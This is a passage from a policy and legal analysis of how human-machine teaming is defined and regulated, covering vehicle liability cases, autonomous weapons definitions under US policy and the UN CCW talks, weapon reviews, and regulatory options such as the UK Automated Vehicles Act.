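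Interface proposes a similar scale of five levels for AI agents, with liability moving from user to developer as autonomy increases. This would give courts a starting point, but it would also give developers a reason to understate their products' autonomy.

Vague descriptions also cause problems when they influence what users expect, as "Autopilot" did in *Benavides* and "teammate" could. A definition of human-machine teaming written for lawyers would not solve this problem, because buyers form their expectations from advertisements and product names.

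Many claims fail for lack of evidence. Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026) describes a New York case in which a woman said that a faulty touchscreen had made her lose control of her Tesla. The judge dismissed the claim because she had no expert witness to support it. The *Benavides* plaintiffs had experts and detailed records of the accelerator, the steering wheel, the strikeouts and the detection of the Tahoe, but the two sides still disputed whether Tesla had concealed data after the crash. Judge Bloom rejected the argument that it had done so in bad faith. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses this problem by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

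Other problems arise when the law sets no specific duty. Tesla argued that no law or industry standard in 2019 required it to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, so the jury had to decide after a death whether the company should have done so. Arizona had few rules for testing automated cars, and the NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to Herzberg's death. If Arizona had required two people in each test car, or working emergency brakes, prosecutors would have had a specific breach by Uber to investigate.

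## Military definitions and the law on weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires each state that has joined the treaty to determine, when it acquires a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use. The article covers weapons and methods of using them, but has no category for teams. When an army describes a new capability as a human-machine team, its lawyers still have to work out what they are reviewing and who would be responsible for an unlawful attack.

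### How armed forces use the term

The British concept note of 2018 describes human-machine teaming as the effective integration of people, AI and robotics into warfighting systems. This definition covers much of what a modern force might buy, including software used only at headquarters, and it does not specify who makes which decisions. A missile crew could qualify whether it checks every target or fires at whatever the radar recommends. No newer British definition seems to have replaced it, although the ministry issued internal rules on AI in November 2024.

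Under a strict reading of the Australian Army's results-based definition, a drone and its operator stop being a team if an upgrade lets the drone find and attack a target that it once needed the operator to recognise. This is odd because the legal questions become most serious at the same point.

US Army aviators have used the older American term, "manned-unmanned teaming", to mean the coordinated use of soldiers, crewed and uncrewed vehicles, robots and sensors to improve awareness, lethality and survival. This definition does not specify who selects the targets. Some newer Pentagon language mentions neither teams nor operators. For example, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the mission of a planned US command for drones and robots, which is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" with industry.

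NATO's technical standard for drones, STANAG 4586, is more precise about control. It grades a crew's control over a drone in five levels, from receiving its data second-hand to controlling it from launch to landing. An inspector could check the level, but it describes only what the crew can do with the drone. Two drones at the same level might differ completely in which decisions are automated.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

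The term "autonomous weapon system" carries more legal weight than "team". In the United States, it comes from Defense Department Directive 3000.09, an internal policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator watches it and can override it. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the targets or specific groups of targets, but software may find, track and rank potential targets and determine exactly when to fire.

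Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, unless an exemption applies. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval. One exemption covers supervised autonomous systems that defend a ship or base against a sudden mass attack.

Under the directive, the people who command or operate either kind of weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but the directive does not fix a level. US diplomats told UN talks in 2018 that the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgement does not require manual control. On that view, a commander who decides where and when to launch a weapon might exercise enough judgement without seeing the target.

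The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology. To qualify, it must be able to identify a target, select it and attack it while no operator intervenes in those steps. The combination does not include people, so calling the people and the weapon a team does not change what the definition applies to.

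One of the main disputes of 2025 was whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the word "identify". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes an earlier draft that covered weapons able to "select and engage" a target. Several delegations supported that wording, but a few insisted on adding identification. The addition could narrow the definition, because a weapon might fall outside it if a person identified the target and the machine did the rest. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair restored "identify" but addressed this concern by adding a paragraph under which a weapon can still be autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of the target.

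The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons by only two functions, selecting targets and applying force to them.

The table applies the US directive and the December draft to the pilot and drones, supposing that the drones are armed.

| Arrangement | US directive | UN draft of December 2025 |
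|---|---|---|
| The drones label vehicles, and the pilot chooses one and fires | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| The drones propose a target, and attack only if the pilot presses "approve" | Probably semi-autonomous | Probably not autonomous |
| The pilot chooses a column of lorries, and the drones choose which lorries to hit | Semi-autonomous if the column is a "specific target group" | Unclear: the pilot identified the column, but may only have set the target's parameters |
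| The drones choose and attack unless the pilot stops them | Autonomous, with supervision | Autonomous |

A government could use the language of teaming to keep a weapon outside these rules. Calling the weapon part of a team would not be enough, since both definitions depend on what the weapon can do without a person. But the government could add an "approve" button and describe the pilot as the team member who makes the decision. That would move the drones from the last row of the table to the second. There was no difference between approval and veto in Douer and Meyer's model when it left out time pressure, and a pilot with seven seconds to decide may approve nearly everything. The objection is therefore a good one wherever approval is nominal, much as it was for the loan officer who clicked through low scores.

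Since about 2013, campaigners have promoted a different phrase, "meaningful human control". It is stricter than the American wording, because a person can exercise judgement while planning an attack but control suggests some power over what happens later, though it is no easier to measure. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN talks asked delegates in 2025 whether a person must always oversee the moment of selection and attack, or whether control can come earlier. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed practical measures, such as limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time. A military lawyer could check most of these from the mission orders and the weapon's design, without deciding whether the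 control was "meaningful".

### Reviewing a weapon that comes with a crew

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies to a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The word "method" includes how people use a weapon, which makes the article easier to apply to human-machine teams. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons says that lawyers cannot assess a weapon without considering how soldiers will use it. Britain and Australia have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but its policy requires legal reviews.

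For a team, the reviewer could examine the machine, the software, or the machine together with its trained operators and their procedures, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the drones' software wrongly labels 8 per cent of civilian lorries as military. If trained pilots have time to look closely and correct three-quarters of these errors, 2 per cent of the lorries remain in danger. If the pilots must decide in seconds and correct only a quarter of the errors, 6 per cent do. A review of the software alone would use 8 per cent, while a review of the team might use 2 or 6 per cent, depending on the mission the reviewer assumed.

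Reviewing the machine alone is not always the more cautious option. A test of the USS Vincennes's combat system without its crew would have missed the danger, because the crew overruled the system's correct identification.

It is also hard to decide when a state must repeat the review. The December draft calls for a new review when a modification significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. A software update could clearly qualify. Shortening the pilots' training course, or having one pilot watch six drones instead of two, could raise the error rate just as much without modifying the weapon. The draft covers training and automation bias in separate provisions, which do not call for a new legal review when either changes.

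The most workable approach is probably to review the machine with a particular version of its software, and to make the approval conditional on how people will use it. The approval might then hold only for pilots who have completed a certain course, control no more than two drones and have at least 30 seconds for each decision. The air force would need another review to relax any of these conditions. In the description of an event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute says that states specify how people and machines will interact, and carry out legal reviews, while they are buying a weapon. If a review happens after that, the contract may already determine how much time the pilot gets.

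No international body checks these reviews, and states rarely publish them, so a government that relies on its pilots to catch errors does not have to show outsiders that the pilots catch them.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack

The December draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". A drone therefore cannot share responsibility, even if its operators call it a teammate. Three kinds of responsibility can still apply to people and states, and each depends differently on human knowledge and control.

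Individual criminal responsibility is the hardest to establish. For most war crimes, the statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge. A pilot who destroys a refugee convoy, honestly believing it is military, does not intend to attack civilians. In the *Galić* case (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as well as intent, but not mere negligence. Under that standard, a pilot who knew that the labels were often wrong and fired without opening any images might be guilty.

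Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. A prosecutor has to show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A drone cannot commit a crime, so if the drones misled an innocent pilot, there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. The commander might still be individually guilty, for example for lowering the labelling threshold despite reports of mistaken strikes, but the prosecutor must then prove the commander's own guilty state of mind.

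A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if no individual is guilty. But some of the rules depend on what people could have found out. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If the pilot could safely have flown closer to look, the state may have broken this rule even though the pilot committed no crime. If nobody could feasibly have discovered the mistake, the attack itself may have been lawful, and the victims' families might have to argue that the state should never have approved the software.

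The way an army describes teaming could become evidence in such a case. If instructors told pilots to trust the drones as they would a wingman, a prosecutor would find it harder to prove that the pilot was reckless to do so. Those instructions would also support an argument that the state had not taken proper precautions.

### Software that recommends targets

Much of the AI that armed forces are known to use in targeting recommends targets to people. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts.

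In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that image-recognition software from a programme called Project Maven had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. She said that a person checked the result of every step that involved AI.

None of these reports settles whether a particular strike was lawful. Even if +972's account is correct, the software it describes would probably not be an autonomous weapon under the US directive or the December draft, because officers approved the targets and other people carried out the attacks. To decide whether the reported 20-second checks met the duty to verify, a court would need to know what else the officers had seen, how often the software was wrong and whether a longer check was feasible.

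This is a serious gap if the aim is to keep people in charge of decisions to kill. An officer who approves a computer-generated list may influence the outcome less than one who launches an autonomous weapon at a lone warship, yet the special rules cover only the second case.

### The dispute over the US directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The aim, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The Washington Post found that the government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

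In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026), Noah Tan argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. Tan writes that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a critical gap, the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

There is a good case for keeping the core of the definition, which is who selects the target, because that test makes sense whether the weapon uses a 1980s radar or a neural network. An update could specify what counts as selecting. At present, a pilot who studies a vehicle for a minute and one who presses "approve" by habit could both count as having selected it.

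The argument for replacing the definition is that it applies only to weapons. A program used at headquarters to list targets does not fire anything, so no rewording of "select" would bring it under the directive's approval process. But the Pentagon could instead write a separate rule for targeting software, which would leave the weapon definition intact and probably cause less confusion.

Congress has mostly asked for information so far. Its defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify it of changes to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) wrote in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* in July that senators were taking steps to restrict military AI, but that important gaps in civilian protection remained. Senator Gallego of Arizona (2026) asked in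 a letter about the directive what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked how the Pentagon weighs rapid adoption against the risk that an adversary manipulates a weapon into hitting civilians or friendly troops.

Congress may soon have more influence, because the planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs its authorisation. The Pentagon wants the command operating by 1 October 2027. But according to Vincent, the officials in charge wrote that the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

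### The UN talks in 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

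One of those changes, forced by the United States and Russia, removed a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to a later Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The Xinhua report adds that the two countries removed requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably and for users to consider ethics. Each country brought about ten lawyers to the final closed session.

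The requirement for human review would have been hard to fit with the definition. If a person had to check every target just before the attack, the weapon would arguably no longer select targets without human intervention, so the requirement would apply only to weapons that violated it. The requirement would make more sense as a duty to check the kinds of target in advance, or as a rule for software that recommends targets.

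The wording on control changed too. The December draft had "human judgement and control", but in September the chair and Türkiye's delegate both referred to "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" no longer clearly describes "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia agreed that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

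The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for stricter rules that do not depend on the quality of human control. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning is a military objective only while they use it, and may be full of civilians by the time a weapon strikes. The proposed limit would have barred autonomous drones from attacking the convoy if it consisted of ordinary lorries, so nobody would need to measure the pilot's contribution. The limit would not apply if the pilot made the final choice, because the drones would then not be autonomous weapons.

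In November the member states met in Geneva for the treaty's review conference, where they had to decide whether to negotiate a binding agreement. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes a plan for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years. A clear majority backed the plan early in the week, but the conference decides by consensus, so any member can block it.

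*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account, describes how the wording changed on the final night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

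According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working on an instrument, but the states have not yet decided what legal force it will have. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already covers these weapons. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could go ahead without Russia and the United States, but it would not bind them unless they joined.

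## Ways to regulate without an agreed definition

States at the UN talks have argued for years about what an autonomous weapon is and still have no binding rules. Lawmakers who want to regulate human-machine teams sooner may prefer rules that work without agreement on what a team is. They could require everyone who builds or uses a system to make it safer, or regulate the person and the machine as one system. They could also assign responsibility by legal role, or write a separate definition for each law and make companies disclose who does what.

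### A duty for everyone in the chain

Under a chain of responsibility, everyone who designs, supplies or uses a system must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Walker-Munro and Assaad borrow the idea from Australian law on heavy vehicles. If a lorry driver in Australia falls asleep and crashes, investigators can examine whether others also broke this duty, such as the manager who set the schedule or the customer who insisted on delivery by six in the morning.

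Whether a precaution was reasonably practicable depends on which controls were available, how suitable they were, and whether their cost was in proportion to the risk. Walker-Munro and Assaad think this makes the test flexible enough for armed forces, since a precaution that suffices in training may be inadequate in a foreign war. They also point out that designers and manufacturers can control risks more easily than soldiers in combat can.

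They set out duties for each stage of a system's life. The table gives examples, with questions an investigator might ask about the refugee convoy that the drones mislabelled as military.

| Stage | Examples of duties | Question about the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Obtain legal and ethical advice; examine whether the functions to be automated suit the purpose | Should software label lorries as targets at all, when civilians use the same ones? |
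| Manufacture | Test components to at least the industry standard; investigate incidents fully | Did the manufacturer look into earlier wrong labels? |
| Testing | Test often and in every intended environment; turn unresolved safety concerns into mandatory warnings | Did the tests include lorries full of civilians? |
| Contract | State where and for what the system is meant to work; disclose safety issues | Did the contract cover searches of roads that refugees use? |
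| Service | Test for the intended use without relying on the manufacturer's tests; allow only competent operators | Did the squadron retest the software after lowering its threshold? |
| Deployment | Make sure that a human decision-maker can intervene at any time | Did the pilot have the time and the means to check the label? |

An investigation might find breaches at several stages. Walker-Munro and Assaad cite the view that everyone involved can bear full responsibility for the same harm, so nobody has to divide the blame into percentages the way the Florida jury did. A court would still have to decide how heavily to punish each party.

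They would hold the pilot partly liable for bombing the convoy without visually verifying the target, but that conclusion seems premature. If flying low enough to see the passengers would have brought the aircraft within missile range, the visual check might not have been reasonably practicable. Sending a drone back for a closer look probably was, if it would have taken only two minutes. But if the pilot's orders allowed only 30 seconds, whoever planned the mission may be the one in breach.

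Walker-Munro and Assaad also claim that under this scheme it is "irrelevant" whether the human or the machine made the decision. They are right that a prosecutor does not have to name either as the decision-maker. But nobody can judge what the pilot could reasonably have done without knowing what the drones displayed, how long the pilot had, and whether the pilot was free to reject the label. A court would need many of the same facts to determine who made the decision. Under the scheme, though, the court does not have to answer the hardest question, which is how far the label influenced the pilot's thinking. It is easier to establish what the pilot could have done, because the display, the orders and the training records all provide evidence.

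Walker-Munro and Assaad admit that the scheme does little about secrecy. Investigators cannot tell whether better testing was practicable if they cannot see the test results. Walker-Munro and Assaad would leave this problem largely to courts and tribunals, and want them to have adequate powers of inquiry and a better understanding of AI.

A more serious objection is the "state of the art" defence, under which nobody is liable for a defect that reasonably practicable testing could not have revealed at the time. The manufacturer might show that no test then known would have exposed the drones' error. The squadron might show that it followed the manual, and the pilot that there was no time for another check. All three would have met their duty, and the refugees' families could hold nobody liable. A chain of responsibility can therefore still leave the responsibility gap that Matthias described.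 Insurance that pays without proof of fault could compensate the families, but it would not make anyone answerable for the attack.

### Regulating the person and the machine together

Walker-Munro and Assaad's scheme includes a popular safeguard, the requirement that a human can always intervene. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) cite a count of more than forty US government policies that require people to oversee or take part in algorithmic decisions. They argue that lawmakers often add the person carelessly, in ways that make both the person and the wider system likely to fail.

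The "MABA-MABA trap" is the mistake of assuming that the strengths of people and machines simply add up. It is named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", such as the one Fitts published in 1951. A policymaker falls into the trap by adding a person to software that copes badly with unusual cases, on the grounds that people are flexible. In practice, the person may follow the software's wrong advice, lose the skills needed to correct it, or slow it down without improving its results.

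Crootof and colleagues illustrate the problem with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The accident looked like human error because the staff took steps that uncovered the reactor's core, but an instrument had indicated that an open valve was closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. If a rule had required one more operator in the control room, that operator would have had the same wrong information.

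Too little trust can also be dangerous. The captain of the USS John McCain, an American destroyer, came to distrust the ship's new navigation system after repeated glitches and often ran it in a backup manual mode. That mode switched off built-in safeguards, which helped make possible the ship's fatal collision in 2017.

Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first state what they want the person to do. They describe nine roles, including correcting errors, keeping operations going when the software fails, giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the people it affects, and slowing the process down. Some people are there mainly to absorb liability, or to keep their jobs (the "warm body" role).

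The role determines what the person needs. A loan officer whose job is to correct mistakes must have the power to change the result, and the bank could test this officer by mixing in files with known errors and counting how many are caught. An officer whose job is to explain refusals must understand the score but doesn't need the power to overturn it.

They also want lawmakers to consider the setting where the person works. Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind the algorithm insists that its score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution for overprescribing, and better training would not remove that pressure.

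Their last recommendation is to regulate the whole system, including its design, the operator's training and the organisation around them. US regulators already do this in a few fields, with very different amounts of detail:

- The railway regulator's rules for certain train-control systems cover how long the operator should stay actively involved (at least thirty minutes at a time) and how many colours a display may use (no more than seven). Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance, so that they can later check them against experience.
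- Some applicants to build nuclear reactors must provide a control room that reflects the latest human-factors principles. The details are in separate guidelines, 563 pages long.
- For some medical devices, manufacturers must test whether the intended users can use the device effectively. The FDA gives them fairly general guidance, presumably because users and settings vary more than they do for trains.

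A regulator who takes this approach can require a usable display and a rested operator without deciding whether the operator and the train form a team. But the regulator must still decide what the system includes. If the system includes the employer, the rules also cover shift patterns and performance targets.

Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act because it made one company responsible for building a system and another for following the instructions, but made nobody responsible for how person and machine worked together. The final Act partly answers this criticism by giving organisations that use high-risk systems their own oversight duties.

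This kind of regulation is expensive, and it works best where failure is easy to recognise. Crootof and colleagues took their examples from fields that expert agencies regulate heavily because mistakes can kill. A regulator can easily tell when a train has passed a red signal, but software that screens tenants may treat thousands of people unfairly without causing any event that a regulator could count. Few housing regulators could write 563 pages about such software. Crootof and colleagues accept that the burden of making human involvement work will sometimes outweigh the benefit. They would then consider audits, performance standards or a right to contest the decision, with or without a person in the process.

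### Legal roles in place of engineering levels

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, responsibility depends on the legal role each party holds while a self-driving feature is on. A minister may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally in at least some circumstances. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Someone who watches the road while the car steers on a motorway therefore remains the driver, and a court need not decide whether the driver and the car are teammates.

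Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, that is generally responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the legal standard. A public register will name this entity. For each feature, the authorisation must specify where it may operate, how the user switches it on and off, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge". If a feature doesn't need one, everyone on board is a passenger, and the Act allows ministers to make a licensed operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

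A user-in-charge is someone who sits where they could control the vehicle but is not controlling it. Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person commits no offence if the vehicle speeds or runs a red light by itself. For other purposes the law still treats the user-in-charge as the driver, so prosecutors could charge a drunk user-in-charge.

The Act is unusually precise about handovers. A vehicle may issue a "transition demand", a signal that the user must take control within a set period. Ministers must write requirements designed to ensure that the user can perceive the signal and has time to prepare, and that the vehicle keeps driving safely in the meantime. The vehicle must also deal safely with a user who fails to respond. The user's immunity ends when the period does, except for offences that result from the vehicle's failure to deal safely with the lack of response.

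The Act also covers the moments after a handover. If the car swerves by itself, and the user takes over but hits a barrier two seconds later, the user commits no offence as long as the swerve caused the crash and the user reacted as a careful and competent driver would. A user who relies on this immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the relevant time, so the case could depend on the vehicle's records.

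Parliament passed the Act after a three-year review by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. Engineers usually classify driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, a standards organisation. The commissions' joint report explained these levels but did not make liability depend on them.

Level 3 shows why the levels would be a poor basis for liability. At that level the car drives itself, but the user must respond to an obvious mechanical failure as well as to a request to take over. The Commissions' recommended test, as quoted in vLex's *The Law Commissions' Joint Report*, requires a vehicle to be safe even if nobody is monitoring it or the road. The test does allow the vehicle to rely on the user to respond to a "clear and timely signal". A Level 3 car that relied on its user to notice a broken suspension would probably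 fail this test, but one that could stop safely by itself might pass.

The levels also describe what a manufacturer designed a feature to do, so a liability rule based on them would give the manufacturer considerable influence over its own responsibility. Under the scheme the Scottish Law Commission outlines, a public authority decides whether a feature counts as self-driving and whether it needs a user-in-charge.

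Little of this applies yet. In May 2026 the official text still marked the rules on authorising vehicles as not in force. No minister can authorise a vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June the government published a draft statement in *Automated vehicles* (2026), where it also promised a further consultation on the details of authorisation. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September. *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS, gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

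Passenger services have their own permit scheme. The government needs the consent of Transport for London, the local transport authority, before it can permit a service in London. According to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), several companies were testing driverless vehicles in the city and hoped to carry passengers before the end of the year, but as of October nobody had launched a fully autonomous passenger service in Europe.

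Legal roles such as "user-in-charge" suit cars because a car can have a distinct mode in which the machine does all the driving. Most human-machine teams have no such mode. A doctor and scan software both contribute to the same reading, and a pilot and drones pass tasks back and forth throughout a mission. A law that made someone the user-in-charge of scan software would first have to specify when the software alone was reading the scan.

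The sharp boundary can also be unfair on the road. A driver who must watch a car that handles 99 per cent of the driving still has all of a driver's duties, although people are bad at staying alert when they have so little to do. These drivers may end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, and they will suffer most if the Act's boundary is in the wrong place.

### Separate definitions and compulsory disclosure

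Legislators can also define teaming separately for each law or leave the word out, and require companies to disclose how people and machines divide the work. A medical regulator needs to know how doctors perform with the software, while a privacy regulator needs to know whether a person considered an applicant's file. The two regulators have no obvious need for the same definition, but both could use many of the facts that companies disclose.

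Hughes and Habli's checklist of twelve questions for researchers is a possible model. They wrote it after finding that papers on "human-AI teams" described very different arrangements. Six questions cover the number of people and AI systems, the field, the goal, each member's role and how the members interact. The other six cover features that Hughes and Habli had recorded for each experiment, such as who leads and how the members depend on each other.

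They wrote the checklist for experiments, so a regulator would have to add questions about who can overrule whom and what happens when the software fails. A disclosure for the doctor and the scan software might look like this:

| Item | On the checklist? | Possible disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Members and goal | Yes | One doctor and one program look for diseased areas on scans |
| Roles | Yes | The program outlines areas; the doctor accepts or dismisses each outline and signs the report |
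| Dependence | Yes | The program works first, then the doctor |
| Leadership | Yes | The doctor leads throughout |
| Authority | Only indirectly | The program cannot change or send a report |
| Handovers | No | None in normal use; if the program fails, the doctor reads the scan unaided |
| Time and information | No | The doctor sees the whole scan and has six minutes on average |

Anyone can check these statements without first deciding whether the doctor and the program are a team. If a patient sues over a missed tumour, the entry about time might be more useful to the court than any definition of teaming.

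Companies may describe how the work is supposed to happen rather than how it does. For example, the employers in the ICO's study would presumably have reported that a person reviewed every candidate, although low scorers often did not get a real review. Regulators would have to compare disclosures with records of actual use. Crootof and colleagues suggest incentives for companies that must explain a person's role. A well-supported description could earn lighter scrutiny, while a false description or a refusal to provide one could lead to a fine or a presumption of bad faith in court.

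Separate definitions also create more work for companies that sell in several markets. A firm that supplies the same drone to an army, a police force and a farm might have to describe the drone's operator in three different sets of terms.

### The case for a common definition

Hughes and Habli argue that researchers need a clearer shared definition to combine their findings. For example, a lesson about sharing leadership, learned from people who play car football with an AI, is unlikely to help a doctor who makes every final decision. They also expect regulators to need clearer definitions, because a regulator may have to oversee a combination, such as a qualified clinician with an AI device, after other rules have dealt with each part separately. Walker-Munro and Assaad similarly write that, even with the chain of responsibility they propose, the law will have to define the technologies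 involved in terms that are clear but broad enough to cover future ones.

These are good arguments for shared terms, but not for a single definition of "team". Two hospitals can compare their results if both record whether the doctor saw the scan before seeing the software's outlines. Calling both arrangements "teams" would not improve the comparison, and using the same word for car football could make it worse.

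A manufacturer certifying cockpit software in both Europe and the United States would save time if officials in both places meant the same thing by "override" and "handover". Agreement on the meaning of "teaming" matters less, because the FAA assigns duties to designers without using that category and has still worked with EASA on common rules.

Contracts are probably the best practical reason for standard wording. Suppose a supplier promises a hospital a system that works "under human supervision", and the hospital later learns that the software files its reports unless a doctor stops it within ten minutes. A large hospital group can have lawyers define "supervision" in the contract, but a small clinic will probably sign whatever the supplier sends, so a standard definition would protect it.

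Opponents of a common definition can reply that existing duties on people are enough. Drivers must watch the road, doctors must take reasonable care, and manufacturers must not sell defective products. This argument is convincing where such duties exist. For example, the jury in *Benavides* could divide the fault between McGee and Tesla without deciding whether McGee and Autopilot were a team.

The case for regulating without a definition is less convincing where the law gives nobody a specific duty, as with the crews of self-driving test cars in Arizona. But a definition would not have supplied the missing duty. If Arizona had only defined human-machine teaming before 2018, Uber could still have cut its test crews from two people to one.
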